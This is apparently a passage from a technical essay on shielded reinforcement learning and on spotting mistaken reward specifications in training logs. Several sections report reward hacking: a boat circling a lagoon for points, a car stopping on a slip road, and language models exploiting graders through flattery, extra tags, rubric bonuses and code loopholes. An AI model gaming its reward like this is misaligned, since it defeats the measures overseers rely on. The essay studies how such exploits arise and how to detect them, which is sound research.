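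A program combines the two into a game like those in reactive synthesis, with the learner in the controller's place. The learner loses if it breaks the rule while the environment is still behaving as the abstraction allows. The program finds every state from which the environment could force a loss, however many moves that takes. The remaining states form the winning region $W$. If $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the game state that follows state $g$ after observation $l$ and action $a$, the shield allows the actions

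$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a)\in W\}$$

It can either give the learner this list before each choice or replace a forbidden action afterwards.

In one published example, a shield must keep a 100-litre water tank from overflowing or running dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 it could reach the limit of 100. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the same shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

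### What the guarantee requires

A shield's safety guarantee holds if the abstraction allows every trace that the real environment can produce. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded learner can break the safety rule only if the environment has already behaved in a way the abstraction rules out. The guarantee depends on which events the abstraction allows, not on how likely they are. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) similarly warns that learners that see only part of the state may break the rule if the model's graph of possible moves differs from the real one.

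Once the environment contradicts the abstraction, the shield no longer protects the learner. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction, so the program counts every state after the contradiction as won. Alshiekh and colleagues merge these states into a single "paradise state", where the shield allows every action.

The shield also provably interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the rule could then be broken in some environment that fits the abstraction and the trace so far. This guarantee is relative to the model, so a shield with an overcautious model can satisfy it and still block harmless actions.

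In the experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. But the abstractions in the two grid worlds were exact, so those results don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

### A slippery floor

A made-up grid shows both kinds of error. The robot must get from the start to the goal without entering the pit.

| Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|
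| free | free | free |
| start | middle cell | goal |
| wall | pit | wall |

Suppose the floor of the middle cell is wet, and one move in ten from there ends in the pit, whichever way the robot was heading. The designer doesn't know this, so in her abstraction every move leads where the robot intends. The shield blocks only the move down from the middle cell, so the robot can take the direct route, which ends in the pit one time in ten. With a correct abstraction, the middle cell would be outside the winning region, and the shield would make the robot go through the top row instead.

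The reward determines whether the learner avoids the middle cell on its own. Suppose the goal is worth 1, a fall ends the episode with no penalty, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The direct route is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ on average and the four-move detour $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, so the learner prefers the direct route across the wet floor. With a penalty of 1 for falling, the direct route is worth $0.9 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.72$, and the detour is slightly better. The learner can then correct the designer's mistake, but only by falling into the pit often enough to estimate the risk.

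Now suppose that a shelf blocks the whole top row and the floor is dry, but the designer believes it is wet. In her model, the environment can force the robot into the pit from the middle cell, so the shield prevents the robot from moving right out of the start cell. Every other move runs into an obstacle. The robot stays where it is and earns nothing, whatever its policy.

The robot could discover that the floor is dry only by stepping out of the middle cell, which it never reaches. Its observations are the same whether the floor is wet or dry, so no learning algorithm can distinguish the two cases, however long it trains. Random exploration doesn't help, because the shield filters random moves too. Alshiekh and colleagues show that shielding amounts to removing the blocked actions from the task, and that learners that normally converge still do so. Here the learner would converge to the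 best policy for a building where the goal can't be reached.

If the shield replaces actions after the learner has chosen them, the designer can have the learner punished for each replacement. The learner would then come to rate moving right as a bad action, although the robot has never made that move. Evidence that the model is wrong has to come from outside the shield's control, such as from a person's inspection or from the robot's moves on the same kind of floor in a place with no pit.

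Alshiekh and colleagues' shield would block the passage even if the model put the chance of a slip at one in a million. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that uses probabilities. It computes each action's risk, which is the chance of eventually breaking the rule if all later actions are as safe as possible, and allows the action if the risk is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the tool would still block the passage if the designer put the chance of slipping at 0.1, but would allow it at 0.01. If every action is too risky, the tool allows the least risky ones, but this wouldn't let the robot in the example take a blocked passage, because staying at the start has no risk.

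Pranger and Könighofer write that building a faithful model "remains a formidable challenge". Their software avoids the problem in its grid worlds by generating the model from the code that defines the world, but a designer can't do this for a real building.

### Repairing the shield during use

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* deals with environments that do something the model rules out. Its method, RepairRL, starts from a hand-written GR(1) specification. One test is a pump in a mine:

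- **Guarantee 1:** if the water is high, the pump is on at the next step.
- **Guarantee 2:** if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- **Assumption 1:** after two steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- **Assumption 2:** high water and methane never occur together.

If they do occur together, the pump can't satisfy both guarantees. RepairRL handles this as follows:

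1. At every step, a checker compares what has happened with the assumptions. If one has failed, it pauses the learner.
2. ILASP, the rule-learning program that Prob-IRM also uses, weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed trace. In the mine, it can simply delete assumption 2.
3. The synthesis tool Spectra checks whether a controller could still meet all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield from the weaker assumptions.
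4. If not, Spectra finds a way for the environment to force a failure, and ILASP weakens the guarantees until this no longer counts as one. This can take several rounds. In the mine, guarantee 1 comes to apply only when there is no methane.
5. Spectra computes a new shield from the repaired specification, and the learner continues.

By a theorem, the new assumptions allow the observed trace, some controller can meet the new specification, and neither the assumptions nor the guarantees have become stricter. The learner therefore always has an allowed action after a repair.

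In the experiment, a deep Q-learner trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where assumption 2 held. The tests used a mine where that assumption could fail. Success means keeping both guarantees as they stand after the repair. The results for learners are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Success in training | Success in the changed mine | Reward in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller computed from the original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
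| Controller computed from the repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learner without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learner with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with RepairRL | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The fixed shield enforced both guarantees where it could and let the learner's own action through when the two conflicted. RepairRL obeyed the rules, which slightly reduced its reward, but it earned much more than the controller that followed the same repaired rules without learning. Two other methods, which trained the learner to respect the constraints, succeeded in every training episode but in only about 1% of the tests.

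The second test used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that the submarine has 64 units of oxygen and uses one per step under water. In the changed game, the submarine used two units per step once its supply fell to 48. Over five runs, learners with a fixed shield ran out of oxygen in every test episode and scored 0. Learners with RepairRL never ran out and averaged 59 points, compared with 76 for learners whose shield had the correct oxygen model from the start.

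With the fixed shield, the submarine spent 71% of its time in states from which it could still avoid running out of oxygen, compared with 83% for a learner without a shield. The paper suggests that the shielded learners were better at avoiding enemies, so they survived long enough to run out of oxygen.

### Whether a repair can weaken the wrong rule

RepairRL weakens the guarantees only if weakening the assumptions isn't enough, and drops them only if every smaller change fails. But in the mine, weakening either guarantee would resolve the conflict. The pump could stay off and let the water rise, or run and risk an explosion, and the theorem would hold in both cases. The paper keeps the methane rule on the assumption that pumping in methane is "highly dangerous", which is a human judgement about harm that the specification doesn't contain.

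The success rates don't show whether the choice was right, because the experiment measures success in the mine against the repaired guarantees. In *Seaquest*, success depends only on the oxygen rule, so giving up on a diver doesn't affect the success rate.

The remaining assumptions can also make a repair remove goals that could still be met. In *Seaquest*, the program dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two greatest depths, 68 and 92. The specification assumes that the faster oxygen loss never stops once it has begun, so a full tank would last 32 steps. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a return trip to depth 68 takes 34 steps, two too many. If the faster loss stopped whenever the submarine refilled its tank, and began again when oxygen fell to 48 units, a full tank would last $16 + 24 = 40$ steps. The submarine could then rescue the diver at depth 68, and the program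 would have been wrong to drop that goal.

A false reading could cause a needless repair. If the methane detector gave one false alarm while the water was high, the checker would register a failed assumption and the program would weaken the pumping rule. The method has no step that makes a rule stricter again.

The repair also has to happen before the harm. In the published *Seaquest* log, the checker detects the faster oxygen loss when the submarine is at depth 35, about nine steps from the surface. The submarine still has 48 units of oxygen and needs only about 18 to surface. In the grid with the wet floor, the first slip breaks both the assumption and the safety rule, so the repair comes too late to prevent that violation.

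The checker triggers a repair only when the environment does something the assumptions forbid, so an imagined danger never triggers one. For example, a dry floor doesn't contradict an assumption that the floor may be slippery. The checker also can't test assumptions about what must eventually happen. When the designers added a guarantee that high water must always recede eventually, they also had to assume that methane would repeatedly clear for two steps in a row. After a long wait, the checker can only issue a warning, because the methane might still clear later.

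### Shields that learn their own model

A program can also build the model from the learner's experience, but the early shields are then based on little data. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) start with a shield that allows every action. After every 1,000 episodes, their program infers a new model from all the recorded traces and computes a new shield. They tested this method in 24 grid worlds with slippery floors and pits, repeating each experiment 30 times.

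In one medium-sized grid, the learners consistently fell into pits at first, even with a shield. Those with a shield began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and those without one took about twice as long. In another family of grids, where the pits were farther from the best routes, the shield made almost no difference. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete safety, because the learner has to experience some violations before the program can predict them.

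The program has to treat untried actions as either safe or unsafe. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an untried action doesn't affect safety, since otherwise the learner couldn't explore. For the final shield, they propose treating every untried action as a violation. This would protect the learner from unknown dangers, but it could also block harmless routes that the learner never tried.

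In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) also allow untried actions. Their program treats two situations as the same if long enough sequences of events from both have matched, so it can block an action in a situation even if the learner has never tried it there. The shield is certain to be safe only once the learned model covers everything the real system can do.

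Over 30 runs, a shield built from a learned model reduced the number of training episodes in which a simulated racing car spun off the road by about 77%. In a small grid with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of episodes with a collision fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The controllers trained with the shield also performed worse there, avoiding collisions in 73% of test episodes and earning an average reward of 0.07, compared with 80% and 0.37 for controllers trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues think that the program that learned the model sometimes generalised too far and blocked useful exploration. A learned model can therefore include dangers that do not exist too, and the shield then limits the experience that could correct the error.

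*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 21 configurations with 100 runs each and found that the first update to the shield usually had the largest effect. It typically produced a very different shield, so the learner was suddenly training in what was in effect a different environment.

A shield can also take into account how little data it has. Suppose a robot has crossed the middle cell of the example grid ten times without slipping. The simplest estimate of the chance of slipping is zero, but even if the true chance is 10%, ten dry crossings in a row happen about 35% of the time. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace each estimated probability with a set of probabilities that contains the true one with a chosen confidence. Their shield limits the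 chance of breaking the rule under the worst probabilities in the set. For a rule that only forbids certain states, it uses an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on that chance, which is 1 in a forbidden state and elsewhere satisfies

$$\beta(s) \ge \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}[\beta(s')]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible transition probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$. The guarantee holds for the real environment with the same confidence, both during and after training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also show in experiments that shields based on single estimates can violate safety.

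As the data grow, the sets shrink and the shield allows more. By a rough calculation, 100 dry crossings would show with 95% confidence that the chance of slipping is below about 3%, and 300 would show that it is below 1%. But the data have to come from earlier runs or a simulator, so someone may still have to cross the floor without this shield or trust that the simulator is accurate.

### Guaranteed safe AI

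*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general, including ones much more capable than these learners. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. The guarantee depends on the world model, so a system with a correct proof can still take a dangerous action if the model leaves out the danger.

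To handle such errors, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. The verifier can also work with a set of models or a probability distribution over them. This is meant to cover both Bayesian uncertainty, where people can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can't.

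Overestimating what can happen protects against omitted dangers, as a cautious abstraction does for a shield, but both can rule out useful actions. In the example grid, a designer who adds every conceivable slip closes the only route to the goal. A model of a whole city or economy that allows for every possibility might leave the system with very few actions it could prove safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone also relies on assumptions. A self-driving car may drive a million miles safely, then become less safe because human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. They add that powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself, so developers should assume that conditions will change. This argument is a good reason not to rely on past tests, but it applies equally to a world model written before those changes.

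Building the model may be the hardest part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design in its research agenda, but notes that formal world models "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that future research should develop agents that learn such models as they act, refining their predictions while building a symbolic model that a program can check.

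Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield implements part of the proposal on a small scale, since its guarantee covers a set of models. But these models all have the same states and differ only in their transition probabilities. In the example grid, the set can include different estimates of how slippery the floor is, but if the designer left out the pit, it is missing from every model.

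## Whether training curves reveal a mistaken specification

If the designer leaves the pit out of every model, no calculation with those models can reveal the omission. She has to notice it in the robot's behavior, which she mostly follows through training curves, graphs of logged quantities such as reward, episode length and subgoal success. Some mistakes are visible in these curves, but the reward curve can look perfect even when the reward is wrong.

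### A boat that scored well without finishing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The learner found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

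The designers were wrong about where the targets were, and the score did not reveal the mistake. It climbed past the human level, as they would have hoped to see with an excellent racer. According to OpenAI, the boat earned more by looping than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. Someone who knew the maximum score for a normal race could have treated anything higher as a warning, but working out that maximum means studying the positions of the targets, which might have exposed the mistake anyway. It would have been simpler to log whether the boat finished each race.

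In this section, "score" means the specified reward, which the learner receives. The true reward measures what the designer wants, whether or not anyone records it.

### Why the reward can't expose its own errors

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use the boat as an example in a general theory. In each state $s$, the learner observes

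$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

where $\dot{R}(s)$ is the true reward, between 0 and 1, and $C_s$ is the distortion in that state. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy for that world.

If any true reward and any distortion are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs up worlds that look the same to the learner. In one version of the boat race, finishing is worth 1 and the lagoon is worth 0, but a distortion makes the lagoon look better. In the other, the designers wanted boats to hit targets, so the lagoon is worth 1 and finishing is worth 0. The observed scores are identical, so a longer log of them doesn't help distinguish the two worlds, and the learner behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so it can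 only gain reward in one by missing it in the other.

Limiting the distortion is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds in which at most two states are corrupt and the learner can reach any state and stay there. A learner that tries to infer the true reward can still do almost as badly as one that maximises the observed reward. It ends up preferring a state whose reward it can learn about only by being there.

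The obstacle disappears if the learner can also find out about a state's reward from elsewhere. Suppose there are two places, A and B, and at most one of them distorts the rewards that the learner observes there:

| Where the learner is | Observed reward of A | Observed reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary learner sees A's reward only in A and B's only in B. The true rewards might be 0 and 1, but they might also both be 0 if B distorts the rewards seen there, or both 1 if A does. A learner that sees the whole table has two matching observations of each reward. Either pair could be wrong only if both places distorted the rewards, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

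A learner can find the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a state known not to be corrupt. It can also do so by observing the reward from more than $2q$ states if at most $q$ of them are corrupt, because the correct observations then outnumber the incorrect ones. Careful human evaluations can supply such data, for example when a person in the laboratory assesses what the boat did in the lagoon. Written stories about good and bad behaviour could also help. Watching a person act is less reliable, since each action gives information mainly about nearby states.

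This remedy works for errors that depend on where the learner is, such as a faulty sensor in one room. If the evaluator shares the designer's false belief, she will give the same wrong answer everywhere, so the majority vote will also be wrong.

Without richer data, a learner can still limit the damage by choosing at random among many states with high observed rewards, although this doesn't reveal which reward was wrong. If one state in a thousand is corrupt and high rewards are common, the bound by Everitt and colleagues limits the average loss to about 6% of the maximum reward.

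### Sudden drops in the true reward

In an experiment, researchers can record the true reward while training on a faulty one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine faulty rewards that each seemed close to the true one. Some gave too little weight to a relevant quantity, such as the penalty for sharp acceleration. Others measured traffic over too small an area, or replaced one quantity with another. One pandemic reward ignored the political damage from restrictions.

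The researchers then made the learners more capable by giving them larger neural networks, finer control over their actions, more accurate observations or longer training. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the specified reward rose. In four of these, the fall was sudden because the learner switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic task, the learner controls a car joining a motorway. The designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. A learner with a small network merges, but one with a larger network stops the car on the slip road, because merging would slow the many cars already on the motorway. This raises the average speed, but it also raises the average journey time, since the stopped car never arrives.

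A designer who tested only small networks would have seen speed and journey time improve together, but this pattern held only for behaviour that small networks could learn. A designer who extended those curves to larger networks would have expected further improvement and would not have foreseen a stopped car.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could recognise problematic policies without the true reward. Their detectors measured how much a policy's choice of actions differed from a trusted policy's. They scored each detector by its AUROC, on which random guessing gets 50%. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one.

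All three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. In the pandemic task, a detector based on an average difference scored about 45%, while one based on the range of differences scored about 88%. A designer would need to know in advance which detector suits her task. She would also need a trusted policy, which she may not have for a new task. A policy that has found a better way to do the job will also differ from the trusted one.

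Training curves can also fail to reveal exploitation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a language model can exploit a grader by adopting a flattering tone, which barely changes the overall distribution of its outputs. It also compares tracking single features such as length or formatting to "whack-a-mole".

### Comparing the reward with an independent measure

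Most recent work on detecting exploits during training concerns language models, which learn from scores that programs or other language models give their answers. The grader often follows a rubric, a written list of criteria, so the specification is still partly hand-written. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the specified score and an independent score rose together until about step 240. The specified score then kept rising to 72%, while the independent score fell from its peak of 31.2% and was still below it at step 600.

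A separate test can also expose a simple gap in a hand-written rule. *R²PO* (2026) describes a training rule that required a model to mark its reasoning and its answer with tags. The test required each tag to appear only once, but the training rule didn't. Late in training, the model began to add redundant reasoning blocks, which the training rule didn't penalize but which failed the test. The variance of the test reward rose suddenly between steps 2,500 and 3,000.

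The size of the gap between the two scores is a poor guide to whether the specification is mistaken. In the medical experiment, the gap was already 29 points when the model was at its best, and it later grew to 44. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a gap is harmless if the specified reward is always the true reward plus a constant, since both then rank every output in the same order. Potential-based shaping has much the same effect on returns from a given starting point, so a designer who uses it should expect a gap even with a perfect plan.

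*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, therefore tracks the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window. It treats a value near 1 as healthy and a drift towards 0 or below as a warning. But the correlation can also fall when nothing is wrong. Once a model scores well on both rewards, most of the remaining variation may be noise, and unrelated noise has a correlation near 0. The study also compares the gains in the two rewards, using the first tenth of training to establish their normal relationship. If the model exploits the reward from the start, the exploit will count as normal.

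Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, measured false alarms directly. They simulated a computing service that trains many language models, and compared rules for stopping a job:

| Stop the job when | Exploiting jobs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| an independent evaluation falls twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| the training loss stops improving | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| training reaches a fixed point | 100% | 64.5% |

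The training loss is the quantity that the training algorithm tries to reduce. It levels off at similar times in healthy runs and in runs where the learner exploits a mistaken specification, so it isn't a good way to tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues generated these training curves from formulas. In every exploiting job, the independent score peaked and then fell, while in healthy jobs it rose throughout, apart from noise. The successful rule therefore tested for exactly the pattern they had built in. When evaluations were much noisier, it caught only 69.6% of exploiting jobs and stopped 14% of healthy ones. It also needs frequent evaluations. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, but evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

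Alarms are also less reliable when exploits are rare. In the main simulation, 60% of the jobs that trained on a learned reward were exploiting it. If only 1% of all jobs were exploiting their reward, about six in ten alarms would be false, given the rule's error rates.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* covers more traditional learners, in Atari games, simulated robots and gridworlds. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and compared their output with expert labels for 2,156 episodes, 21.3% of which contained exploits. The detectors found 81.7% of the episodes with exploits, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. These figures imply false alarms in about 6% of the episodes without exploits. With a simple threshold on the ratio of specified to true reward, only 42.3% of alarms were correct.

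The two detectors that contributed most compare the specified reward with the true one, so the method needs a reliable true reward. The figures also warrant caution because Shihab and colleagues report that exploits usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800, but the full set of 15,247 episodes averages only about 20 for each combination of environment, algorithm and random seed.

### Reading the behaviour as well as the score

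When no independent score exists, a detector can examine what the learner did. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting known faults in a grader. The grader added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a particular layout. They trained a small language model in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six, starting between steps 68 and 478.

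The detector was another language model. It could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from training, but not the scores without the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed which feature had spread, counted how often that feature appeared, and narrowed down when the increase began. The best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors judged samples from each step separately and missed three of the six exploits. Giving one of them the scores didn't help.

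This is consistent with the theorem about corrupt rewards, because the detector had evidence from outside the reward, namely the rubric and what it had already learned about good answers. Wang and colleagues tested the detector only on the six runs with exploits, so they give no false-alarm rate. A phrase or layout can also spread under a sound specification if it improves the answers.

Their runs also suggest why some faults take longer to appear. In the first 60 steps, they compared how often each rewarded feature occurred in good and bad answers. Features more common in good answers tended to spread earlier, presumably because training reinforced them along with the rest of the answer. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model didn't exploit it until after step 450.

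A training run without an exploit is weak evidence that the specification is correct. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and recorded the step at which at least half of a model's attempts used the loophole. This step varied considerably even between repeated runs with the same settings, and models that used the loophole more often at the start didn't always reach that point sooner.

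Deng and colleagues built a simulator that uses small training runs to learn how exploits spread. It predicted when exploitation would typically start under new settings with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with those settings. But the simulator needs an existing detector for the exploit, so it can predict when a learner will start to exploit a known loophole but can't find an unknown one.

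### Other signals and their innocent causes

Other logged quantities have the same difficulty, because a mistaken specification and an ordinary problem can produce the same curve:

| Pattern in the log | Possible mistake | Innocent cause | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes get longer | The robot is looking for something that doesn't exist, or delaying the end to collect more reward | It has found a longer but better route, or learning has become unstable | Watch some of the long episodes |
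| Predictions stay wrong | The model contains a false fact | The outcome is partly random, or the robot is somewhere new | Repeat the same action in the same place |
| The robot keeps choosing a bad ending | The reward makes that ending the best one | The robot hasn't explored enough to find a better one | Compute the best policy for the reward as written |

Episode length can change before reward does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model trained on multi-turn tasks, where the number of turns per episode rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. The guide suggests treating about one and a half times the normal number of turns as a warning. In that case, though, the model's strategy had broken down during training, and the specification wasn't at fault.

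Prediction error can help detect some false facts in the model, such as a door listed as open when it is closed. If an action in a given place never gives the predicted result, the model is probably wrong there. Prediction error is less useful for detecting a badly written reward, because a learner can predict the results of an exploit very well. The learner steering the boat, for example, could in principle have predicted exactly how many points the next lap would bring.

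Some prediction error is also unavoidable. If an action works 90% of the time, even a correct model's mean squared error can't fall below $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, however much data the learner collects. A runtime check of written assumptions is easier to interpret than a general error curve because it shows which assumption failed.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, uses a grid of 25 squares to show how misleading behaviour can be. Reaching the goal takes eight moves and earns 10, with a small penalty for each move before the last. Two pits end the episode, normally with a penalty of 10. If a student changes this penalty to a reward of either 5 or 20, the learner starts entering the pits.

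A learner may settle on a pit instead of the goal because the reward is wrong or because it has explored too little. With a discount factor of 0.95, the route to the goal is worth 6.38 at the start. A pit is four moves away, so a reward of 5 there is worth about 4.0, and a reward of 20 about 16.9. If the reward is 20, the pit is the better choice, and the designer has to change the reward. If it is 5, the goal is still better, and a learner that chooses the pit needs to explore more. Jueng separates the cases by computing the best policy from a complete model of the grid, but designers rarely have such a model of a real building.

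For larger systems, the 2026 guide *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task measures separately from the reward. It also suggests checks for other faults that can look like exploits. For example, if a policy does something that should be impossible, trying to reproduce it with a simple script helps show whether the simulator has a bug.

### What 300 failures show

A subgoal that the robot never reaches seems like clearer evidence of a mistake. Suppose it has failed 300 times, and each attempt independently had the same chance $p$ of success. The probability of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on $p$:

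$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994 \text{, or just under } 1\%$$

The limit applies only to the behaviour that the robot tried, so it doesn't show that the subgoal is impossible. In the flag maze, the chance of making five particular moves that the robot didn't currently prefer was about 7 in 100 million. If a possible subgoal depended on such a sequence, the robot would almost certainly fail all 300 attempts. It would need about 40 million attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

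Failures to reach a possible subgoal are evidence that it doesn't exist only to the extent that the robot should have reached it by now if it did. If the robot would reach a real flag on 2% of attempts, the probability of 300 failures in a row is about 0.2%, so those failures are strong evidence that the flag is missing. If it would succeed on only 0.01% of attempts, the probability is about 97%, so the same failures are almost no evidence about whether the flag exists.

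Attempts in training are also rarely independent. A robot that always turns left at the same junction may fail 300 times for one reason. If a log contains 30 different attempts, each repeated ten times with the same result, it provides only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the chance of success rises from about 1% to about 9.5%. The chance of success also changes as the policy changes. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the 1% limit then applies to the average chance over the 300 attempts, not to the chance under later policies.

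A fixed cut-off also produces false alarms when a plan has many subgoals. If the robot has a 1% chance of reaching each of 20 subgoals on any attempt, each subgoal has a 4.9% chance of 300 straight failures. If the subgoals are independent, the chance that at least one looks impossible is about 63%. Raising the confidence threshold reduces these false alarms but doesn't make the robot try anything new.

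A person or a scripted program can provide better evidence than a training curve by attempting the subgoal directly. One success proves that the subgoal is possible and that the robot's behaviour is the problem. If a competent attempt fails, the designer has reason to inspect the model, starting with the point where the attempt failed.
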